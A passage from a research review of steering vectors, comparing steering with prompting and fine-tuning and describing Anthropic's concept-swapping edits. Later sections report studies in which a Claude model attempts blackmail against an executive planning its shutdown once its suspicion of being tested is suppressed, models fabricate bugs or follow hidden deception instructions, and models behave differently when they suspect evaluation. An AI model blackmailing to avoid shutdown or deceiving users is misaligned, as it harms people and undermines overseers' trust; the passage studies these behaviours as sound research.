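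In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Until then, backward steering had seemed to be a problem with weak vectors, which separate the two groups of texts poorly. Torop and colleagues computed the difference of means at individual attention heads in three recent models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. One direction in Qwen gave a wealth-seeking answer a higher reading than its opposite 97% of the time. But adding more of that direction made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less, at every step across the usable range of strengths.

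They do not claim to know the mechanism. A head might detect a concept and supply a signal that later layers use to suppress it, so amplifying the signal would weaken the concept. Similarly, a thermostat's reading rises with the room's temperature, but raising the reading by hand switches the heating off and makes the room colder.

Torop and colleagues analyse 45 inverted directions, but they selected three for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, so this number does not show how common such directions are. Their attempt to repair inference-time intervention gives a better indication. They added each head's vector, measured whether the states of later heads moved towards the concept or away from it, and reversed the vector's sign if they moved away. This test requires no text generation, and it gave the right sign for 82% of the 90 directions tested, half of them inverted and half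 ordinary. Using it to correct inference-time intervention improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Inverted heads must therefore be common enough among the best detectors to matter in practice. They may also help explain why, in earlier studies, inference-time intervention more than doubled the baseline score for some models and concepts but had no effect or made the results worse for others.

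Other directions steer well but detect badly. Karlekar and colleagues learned directions for grammatical number from data in which 95% of the singular subjects were simple, such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones contained a relative clause, such as "The grandfathers that the father visits". They reversed this pattern in the test data. In GPT-2, the difference of means identified the number correctly only 6% of the time, so it was mostly measuring sentence structure. Yet at the tenth layer it steered better than any other method, making the opposite verb form about three times as likely as the original. The best detector from CARE, their own method, was right 86% of the time, but after steering with it, the original form was still 3.7 times as likely as the opposite.

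A plausible explanation is that the difference of means contained both structure and number, and that structure dominated its readings while the layers that determine the verb responded to the number part. The difference of means is still not a safe choice, because in the same test on Gemma 2B it left the original verb form ten times as likely as the opposite one, while CARE made the two almost equally likely.

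Across 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, CARE gave the best detector in 28 and the best steering in 19. The difference of means steered best in the other 11. CARE's common direction, which it learns from several contexts, also generalised to a new set of safe and unsafe requests, classifying 79.7% correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method. But it did not generalise under every shift. When Karlekar and colleagues reversed the link between harm and prompt style for Qwen 2.5 7B, none of their methods did much better than chance, and most did worse than chance.

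Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of the gap. They measure a concept by the total probability that the model assigns to words typical of it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, and let s be the list of changes in the words' scores when someone adds a small vector to the hidden state. The resulting change in the concept's probability is approximately the covariance of the two lists, with each word weighted by its current probability, and a covariance always splits into three factors:

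change ≈ spread(s) × spread(r) × correlation(r, s)

Here "spread" means standard deviation. The first factor, capacity, is large if a push along the direction changes the model's output at all. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the concept's words before the push. It is 0.5 when P is one half and only 0.01 when P is one in ten thousand. The third, alignment, is positive if the push raises the probability of the concept's words and negative if it lowers it.

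Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering suppressed the concept. This is one possible explanation for the backward steering that Tan and colleagues observed, since the same vector can have positive alignment in one prompt and negative in another. The best direction for a concept varied greatly between contexts, and a direction optimised for one text kept, on average, at most 40% of its alignment in another.

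They also found that the model's output was sensitive to only a small part of the space at any moment, typically equivalent to between 23 and 47 directions, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. An ordinary probe can use the other 99%, so Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes" confined to the 128 directions with the most capacity. The steering score rose by 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 118% in Gemma 2 9B, with Mistral and Qwen in between, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

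This is good evidence that much of an ordinary probe's length lies along directions that later layers don't use. But for steering, the causal probes often did no better than the simpler difference of means. The analysis also works best for concepts with their own vocabulary. A deceptive answer can use the same words as an honest one, so counting typical words might be a poor way to measure deception.

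Turner and colleagues hoped that steering could bring out combinations that no prompt elicits, such as eloquent mathematical prose from a model that has only read eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. This limit is looser than it sounds, because 2.5% of a 128,000-token vocabulary is 3,200 tokens, and small shifts at each word can add up over a paragraph.

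Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to control a decision rather than a style. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, reasoning in text before each move. A non-linear probe used the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of reasoning to predict how settled the model was on one of the four possible moves. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning.

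Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random vector of the same length did. Replacing all 12 hidden states with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding one sentence of text claiming that the model's second choice was correct was far more effective. The model then switched every time when its confidence in the eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was 95% or more.

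Reading and writing are harder to compare here than in the other studies, because the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edit tried to change which move it chose. Still, even completely replacing the 12 states usually left the decision unchanged, presumably because later layers could use attention to read the rest of the reasoning. Fraser worries that the same could happen with anchored concepts.

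### What a successful edit proves

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. Correlation tests whether the direction varies with the concept. Manipulation tests whether strengthening or weakening the direction changes the model's behaviour. Termination tests whether removing the direction reduces performance, as in brain lesion studies. Recovery tests whether the ability returns when the concept is removed completely and only this direction is restored. Most steering experiments, including most of those by Zou and colleagues, test only correlation and manipulation.

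Successfully manipulating a direction shows that later layers respond to it, provided that a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect. A probe cannot show this. Turner and colleagues claim little more for activation addition, which they say establishes causality "at least in the limited set of contexts examined". An anchored concept needs the same test, because anchoring does not determine how later layers use the concept.

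Successfully steering a model along a direction does not show that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it. One of the directions for utility that Zou and colleagues tested detected the concept well and steered the model's text well, yet removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, evidently because the model had other information to work with. Such a direction could easily mislead a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because the steering results would look convincing but the ability would remain after the direction was removed.

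Termination tests are more relevant to that developer, but their results are also ambiguous. If the ability remains, the model may have a second copy of the concept, or the direction may never have mattered. If the ability disappears, the edit may have damaged something broader, such as how the model processes the question. A recovery test could help rule out general damage, but researchers must first remove the concept completely, which raises the completeness problem again.

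## Direct comparisons of steering, fine-tuning and prompting

Most steering experiments compare a steered model with the same model unsteered. This shows whether steering works, but not whether it works better than adding a sentence to the prompt or fine-tuning the model. Studies that compare the methods directly have mostly found that prompting is the best way to get a concept into a model's text. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent have since closed much of the gap, but in a broad test from October 2026, none of them beat prompting without causing more side effects.

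### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and many are narrow. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses without it. The data for each concept cost less than a cent.

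The detection test used about 72 new passages per concept. Some were deliberately misleading because they used an ambiguous word in the wrong sense, such as "bank" for a river bank when the concept was financial institutions. The score is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

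In the steering test, the model had to follow everyday instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a request to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the request is for references to programming, relevant or not, and the instruction asks how to make a cake. A language model then graded each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

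score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent cake recipe with a faint reference to programming gets 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An ordinary cake recipe gets zero, and so does a fluent essay on data structures that never mentions cake. Steering therefore scores zero if it is too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that the response no longer addresses the question. Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best one for each concept using five instructions, and scored it on five others.

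The table gives the main results. The steering scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written request | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small transformation of the hidden states | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | not tested | 0.68 | not tested |
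| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Adds a vector | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a feature's direction | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the probe's direction | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | Adds a vector trained only to steer | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

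Prompting had the highest average steering score, 1.07, which is just over half the maximum. Its lead came entirely from the 9B model, since it tied with LoReFT on the 2B model. The 9B model is presumably better at following written requests, while adding a vector worked no better in it than in the 2B model.

Wu, Arora and colleagues count LoReFT as a fine-tuning method, which is why fine-tuning ranks second. But LoReFT edits the model's hidden states and leaves its weights unchanged, so one could equally call it an elaborate form of steering. LoRA was the only method that changed the weights in the 9B model, and at layer 20 it scored slightly lower than ReFT-r1 (0.60 against 0.63).

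The three best detectors were the difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1, whose scores did not differ significantly. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.91. Most of these concepts evidently have their own vocabulary, so the high scores are weak evidence that the same methods would detect deception.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Zou and colleagues had found the same gap between detection and steering with their "utility" directions, and it also appears with sparse autoencoders. In a variant of the test, Wu, Arora and colleagues used the labelled examples, instead of the published descriptions, to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering got slightly worse.

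AxBench also attributes the poor results of sparse autoencoders partly to the descriptions of their features. If a label is wrong, a feature can have its usual effect and still fail the test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to AxBench by arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its tests score steering at the best of 20 strengths for each pair of feature and label, but they use the average score for prompting, which has no strength to choose. Choosing the best strength favours steering unless the final scores come from instructions that were not used to make the choice, as they do in AxBench.

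### A vector trained like a fine-tuned model

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), Wu, Arora and colleagues' own method, lies between steering and fine-tuning. Like fine-tuning, it uses gradient descent on examples of desired responses. But the model's weights stay frozen, and training produces only one vector, w, which the developer adds to the hidden states as in other steering methods.

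Training adjusts w both to detect the concept and to produce it. The dot product of w with each hidden state, with negative values set to zero, gives a reading for each token. The method multiplies w by the average of the k highest readings and adds the result to every hidden state. Suppose k is 2 and four tokens have readings of 0, 0.5, 3 and 5. The two highest average 4, so the method adds 4w to every state. Gradient descent then adjusts w so that this addition makes the example responses more probable, while a penalty shrinks the readings outside the top two, in this case the 0.5.

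ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. The supervised steering vector, at the bottom of the table, was trained by gradient descent on the same responses but without ReFT-r1's detection part. It may have failed because it was trained at only one strength and then tested at others.

### The edit and the way it is fitted

Five methods in the table make the same kind of edit, adding one vector at one layer, yet their scores on the 2B model range from 0.04 to 0.57. They differ in how they compute the vector. Hewitt's *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026) distinguishes the form of an intervention from its estimator. The form is what the intervention does to the model, such as adding a vector or transforming the state. The estimator is the procedure used to set the numbers, such as averaging, training a probe or gradient descent. A poor score for the difference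 of means therefore doesn't show how well adding a single vector could work, because the difference of means is only one estimator.

A few months after AxBench, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept the same forms of intervention but changed how they are trained. Earlier training had only made the wanted responses more probable. The new method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, one with the concept and one without.

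RePS trains the vector in two opposite situations. When it is added at a randomly chosen strength, the model should prefer the response with the concept. When the part of the hidden state that lies along it is removed, the model should prefer the response without. Write Δ⁺ for the model's preference for the right response in the first situation and Δ⁻ in the second, each calculated from the log-probabilities of the two responses. The training then minimises

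loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as both preferences grow. The removal step is the one-sided version of suppression, which acts only on states with a positive component along the vector.

BiPO, an earlier preference method, compared the steered model with the original, which kept its behavior close to the original's. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped this comparison in RePS because steering is often meant to produce text that the original model would almost never write, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS even gives extra weight to a wanted response to which the original model assigns a low probability.

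RePS beat the older training objective on all four Gemma models tested, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and with all three forms of intervention: a single vector, LoRA and LoReFT. It substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it. Hewitt cites this result, together with BiPO and his own comparison, as evidence that vectors fitted by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and interfere less with other behaviour.

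Vectors trained by gradient descent steer better but are harder to interpret. A difference of means at least describes how the model's states differ when the concept is present. Gradient descent can produce any vector that yields the wanted text, and the result can be strange, as with Hewitt's four-task vector. This matters to a developer who wants to remove the concept, though it may not matter to one who only wants the text.

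The line between steering and fine-tuning is also thinner than the names suggest. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and someone adds to W the table formed from two vectors, v and u. The new output is

(W + vuᵀ)x = Wx + (u·x)v

which is the old output plus a push along v, with a strength that depends on the input. This is the smallest possible LoRA, and it is also activation steering. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, written with colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used this kind of equivalence to explain a much-discussed feat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that edited its weights without any training. The edit turned out to push the activations along a fixed direction, which Astra had built from short synthetic texts with and without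 repetition, because the small model kept getting stuck in loops. Training u, the vector that sets the strength, improved the result further.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested a "shift adapter", a trained shift of the model's states, against LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, a small but statistically significant difference. LoRA had scored only 0.64 on the same model in the original AxBench study. The newer test used shorter responses and different instructions, so it is safer to compare scores only within a study.

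### Single neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons in open models steer behaviour about as well as trained methods, without training or labelled examples. Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. That vector can be used for steering, and the model already contains very many of them.

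This is surprising because neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. But a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still add the same concept each time. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

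Steering with neurons still requires finding the right one. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose candidates using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description of it, and a readout of the vector it writes. The readout may explain why neurons did well where AxBench's sparse autoencoders did badly, because AxBench chose features by what they respond to rather than by their effect on the output. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, filtered out features with little effect on the output, steering became two to three times better, making sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

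Detecting harmful text with the neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Side effects

AxBench checks whether the steered response is fluent and relevant, but a vector could pass both checks and still make the model worse at arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such damage with SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that cover the presence of the concept as well as knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The paper compares 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models used in AxBench.

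No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the concept's expression and the side effects. Trained vectors tended to balance the two better than vectors calculated directly from the model's internal states, such as the difference of means.

One of the strongest methods in SteerScope began as an attempt to copy prompting. Prompts, like steering, act through the model's hidden states. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte take a response that the model wrote under a steering prompt, run it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. The difference shows what the prompt changed at each token, and a simpler function can then learn to imitate it. Their method keeps the steering direction fixed but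 varies the strength from token to token, so it steers strongly only where the prompt would have had a strong effect.

The version that acts at every layer raised the concept grade in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points on the 0-to-2 scale. It also worsened the side-effect measures, which Yang and colleagues put on a common scale, by an average of 0.12. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the use, because the average gives equal weight to small losses in mathematics and in resistance to harmful requests, and a developer may care far more about one of them. Other weights might change the ranking.

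Yang and colleagues also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after fitting the methods on English. The concept often still appeared, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant, so checking only for the concept would have made the vector appear to transfer well.

Blas and colleagues came to a different conclusion about prompting. They tested personality traits in 14 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the best type of difference-of-means vector beat an established prompting method in 11 of them, by 3.6% to 16.4%. They attribute this result to their more thorough search for the right steering strength. That may well be part of the reason, since an earlier study with a very similar method found that prompting worked better.

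The scoring may also have favoured steering over prompting. To avoid the cost of having a frontier model grade every response, Blas and colleagues trained a small classifier on the same statements they had used to calculate the vectors. A vector could therefore score well just by pushing the model towards the wording of those statements, an advantage the prompt lacks. The choice of target may matter too. A steady push at every token seems well suited to personality, which affects the tone of a whole response, and less suited to something that should appear once or twice, such as a reference to programming in a cake recipe.

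### Data, running costs and combinations

Prompting needs the least preparation, because a description of the concept is enough. Steering with neurons needs no labelled examples either, but it requires access to the model's internals to choose and use the neurons. AxBench and RePS trained each vector on 72 examples or pairs per concept, while Blas and colleagues used 1,000 short statements per trait. Yang and colleagues found that some methods lose much more performance than others when they have less data. Some newer methods train one auxiliary network on many concepts, and the network then produces a vector for a new concept from its description. These methods still need data to train the network, but many concepts can share it.

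Adding a vector at run time takes almost no extra computation. A prompt takes up space in the context, and the model has to process its tokens. LoRA adds no computation if the developer merges it into the weights, as in the equation above. But a company that serves many customers with different adapters can't merge them all into one model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues note that swapping them during use takes extra computation. A vector's strength is also easier to adjust in small steps. Someone who wants slightly less formality can lower the strength by a tenth, whereas rewording a prompt may change the response by any amount.

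AxBench tests concepts one at a time, so it is harder to judge how well each method combines them. A prompt can easily include two requests, but two steering vectors may interfere when added together. In Hewitt's extreme case, the sum of two vectors produced a third behaviour that neither had produced alone. Hewitt also cites two other studies that had trouble steering for several concepts at once, though both offer ways to improve it.

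Steering vectors work better when applied one at a time. Blas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and switched vectors as it wrote. The essay begins warmly, portrays Nemo's father as a sadist for a paragraph, and then recovers. A user could ask for something similar in a prompt at the start, but couldn't control when the switch happened.

The most effective combination may be a prompt together with a steering vector. In Blas and colleagues' tests, using both beat the prompt alone and the vector alone in 13 of the 14 models, with a gain of 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt alone. The same classifier graded these responses, and it may be biased towards vectors, but that can't easily explain why adding a prompt to the vector also helped. A developer who controls both the prompt and the model may therefore not need to choose between the two methods.

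### A user who asks for the opposite

Prompting has a weakness when the developer and the user want different things. If the developer's prompt forbids a subject, the user can ask the model to ignore that rule. Both instructions are text in the model's input, so a cleverly worded request can override the developer's. A steering vector acts on the hidden states whatever the text contains, so a user who can only type cannot switch it off.

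Wu, Yu and colleagues tested how well their interventions could suppress concepts. RePS suppressed them about as well as the older training objective on the Gemma 2 models, and better on the larger Gemma 3 models. Steering showed its clearest practical advantage in any of these comparisons when the researchers attacked the models with prompts designed to get around the restriction. The interventions kept working, while instructions in the prompt often failed.

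A steering vector does not always work better than text. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, one sentence changed the model's next move far more reliably than a steering vector did. The concepts in RePS were mostly subjects or features of style, and keeping a model from mentioning apple trees is much easier than keeping it from using knowledge that it could express in many different ways. The protection also lasts only while the vector is in place, so it offers little against someone who has the weights and runs the model without the vector.

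### Comparisons with an anchored model

No published comparison appears to include an anchored model. All 23 methods in SteerScope work on a model that has already been trained. Fraser planned to compare anchoring to sparse autoencoders and to gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of its weights.

AxBench applies all its methods to the same Gemma models, so differences in score come from the methods. Anchoring can't be added directly to this comparison because it produces a different model. A fair test would need a twin trained in the same way on the same data, but without anchors. Researchers could first compare the two models before any edit to see how much anchoring reduces general ability, then apply RePS or the difference of means to the twin. They would also have to choose the concepts before training, whereas adding a new concept to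 AxBench costs less than a cent.

The test would also have to change, because AxBench scores methods on how well they insert a concept into text where it doesn't belong, while anchoring is mainly meant to remove one. A direction could be excellent for removal but mediocre for insertion. The suppression experiments with RePS are closer to what anchoring requires, especially if the users in the test try hard to bring the concept back.

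## Concept interventions on frontier models by their developers

University groups can run nearly all the models in the comparisons so far. The largest commercial models are closed, so in practice only their developers can edit their hidden states. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues described swapping one concept for another inside several Claude models, which often changed the answer in the expected way. They also found that a concept's direction can control what a model reports without affecting other uses of the same information.

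The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that some of a language model's concepts play a similar role. Even if that comparison is wrong, we can learn about controlling models from the edits.

### A direction for every token

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, unlike most of the methods described so far, which start from texts with and without a concept. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the hidden states that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

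A tiny change to one number in a hidden state changes the final layer's states at that position and at later ones. A table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages and averaged them to get one table, J, for each layer. They then multiplied it by W, the table of weights that turns final states into token scores:

J = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state at position t), for t′ ≥ t

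lens vectors = rows of WJ

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. If raising the first by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.006 on average, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by 0.008, the lens vector for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of this vector with a state measures how strongly the state disposes the model to say "spider". Repeating this with every token's lens vector gives a ranked list of words for that state.

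Averaging removes effects specific to one passage, but it also hides the differences Shafran and Geva found between contexts. The lens defines each direction by its effect on the output, unlike an ordinary probe.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they gave the next token.

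### Swapping spider for ant

Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts by measuring how much of each lens vector a state contains and swapping the two amounts. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Making this swap at every token position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

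They repeated the test on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer matching the replacement concept became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A broader experiment tested whether the same swap would work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the edit, so the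 model may have been representing those concepts along other directions.

The swaps might work only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network. This is good evidence that the model used "spider" as a step towards the answer.

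The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, using a version of the difference of means, and split each direction into two parts. The part made up of a few lens vectors typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's squared length, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's lens readings at their original values. Most of a direction can therefore carry information about a concept but have little influence on this kind of reasoning, which is consistent with the gap between detection and control in smaller models.

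Removing a concept is harder than these results might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model evidently had other information about the language, independent of the edited directions. A developer who tested the edit only by asking questions would wrongly conclude that it had replaced the concept.

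### Removing the suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, so some researchers suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Gurnee and colleagues removed concepts from Sonnet 4.5 during a test in which the model has access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Without edits, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, it declined on ethical grounds.

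Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected in comments invited and published by Anthropic that the edit may only stop the model from writing words such as "test" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). This could still change its behavior, because a model is less likely to act on a suspicion it has not written down. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce a 7% rate of blackmail, about four of those runs should have ended in blackmail.

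The edit could also affect the measured behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They picked the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which the model said it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity over the rest of the reasoning.

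In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. This edit cut that share to at most 1.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons at their averages had little effect. The edit also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, as one would expect if it had been refusing because it suspected a test. But refusals fell even in runs that had never mentioned a test, and whether a run mentioned one explained only 4–10% of the drop.

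Feng and colleagues then repeated the edit but left the neurons' combined output along the refusal direction unchanged. This restored about half of the lost refusals, though the model still rarely mentioned tests. If the original edit had lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, about 10 of those points would have come from weakening refusal directly and at most 2 from the missing statements about tests.

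These figures come from a different model, kind of edit and behaviour, so they do not show how much of the blackmail result is spurious. They do suggest that the missing words, which are Nanda's explanation, may matter less than an overlap between the concepts. Anthropic could run a similar check by removing the 28 vectors while preserving any part of them that lies along directions for ethics or refusal. Feng and colleagues list 2025 work by Anthropic among earlier studies in which steering changed both test awareness and safety-related behaviour, and the same doubt applies to that work.

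The workspace paper contains a sign of such overlap. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a poet to a demon, and also gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant drifted away from Claude's usual persona. At the start of the assistant's turns, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the lens readings, but not when the model kept its default persona. A developer might use such readings to detect drift and decide when to intervene. But "fictional" was also one of the 28 words in the blackmail experiment, so removing it may have changed how the model distinguished a role from its normal persona, as well as how much it suspected a test.

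### Training the model to reflect when asked

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with "counterfactual reflection training" on Haiku 4.5. They had the model work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

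To produce the answers, the researchers showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on its task. They then deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model to write the reflection without them. The training rewarded only the text of the reflection, not any change in how the model did the task.

In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. Haiku 4.5 had to write a progress report. Another model scored the report from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The second test used 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as a medical consultant who must promote traditional remedies over proven ones. The researchers then removed the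 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection from both the original and the trained model.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, vectors removed | After training | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest in both tests. In the fabricated bug test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the ethical concepts probably caused the change. The second test is less clear, because removing the vectors undid about half of the improvement but also made the original model more deceptive. Part of the rise in deception may therefore reflect the loss of ethical concepts that were there before the training.

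Nanda liked the technique but thought it gave little support to the workspace theory in particular, because other theories of how language models work could also have motivated it. That seems right, since training a model to explain why fabrication is wrong might make it more honest under many theories. The removal experiment is stronger evidence than the training result alone, because it links the change to particular directions.

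### Models that notice the edit

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their hidden states. He added a concept direction, such as one for "bread", to those states and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. They sometimes detected it and named the concept, but not reliably. Researchers who run steering experiments usually assume that the model cannot detect such changes.

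*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), from a team that included Anthropic researchers, repeated the test on open models with 500 concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect injections and tested them on 121 concepts not in the training data. The table shows how often a model reported an injection. The two studies used different injection strengths, so their rates are not directly comparable.

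| Model | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. After that training, it reported few of the injections but made no false reports. Removing the refusal direction raised its detection rate sharply, so its default answers understate what it can detect. It may have underreported injections because it had learned to deny having thoughts at all.

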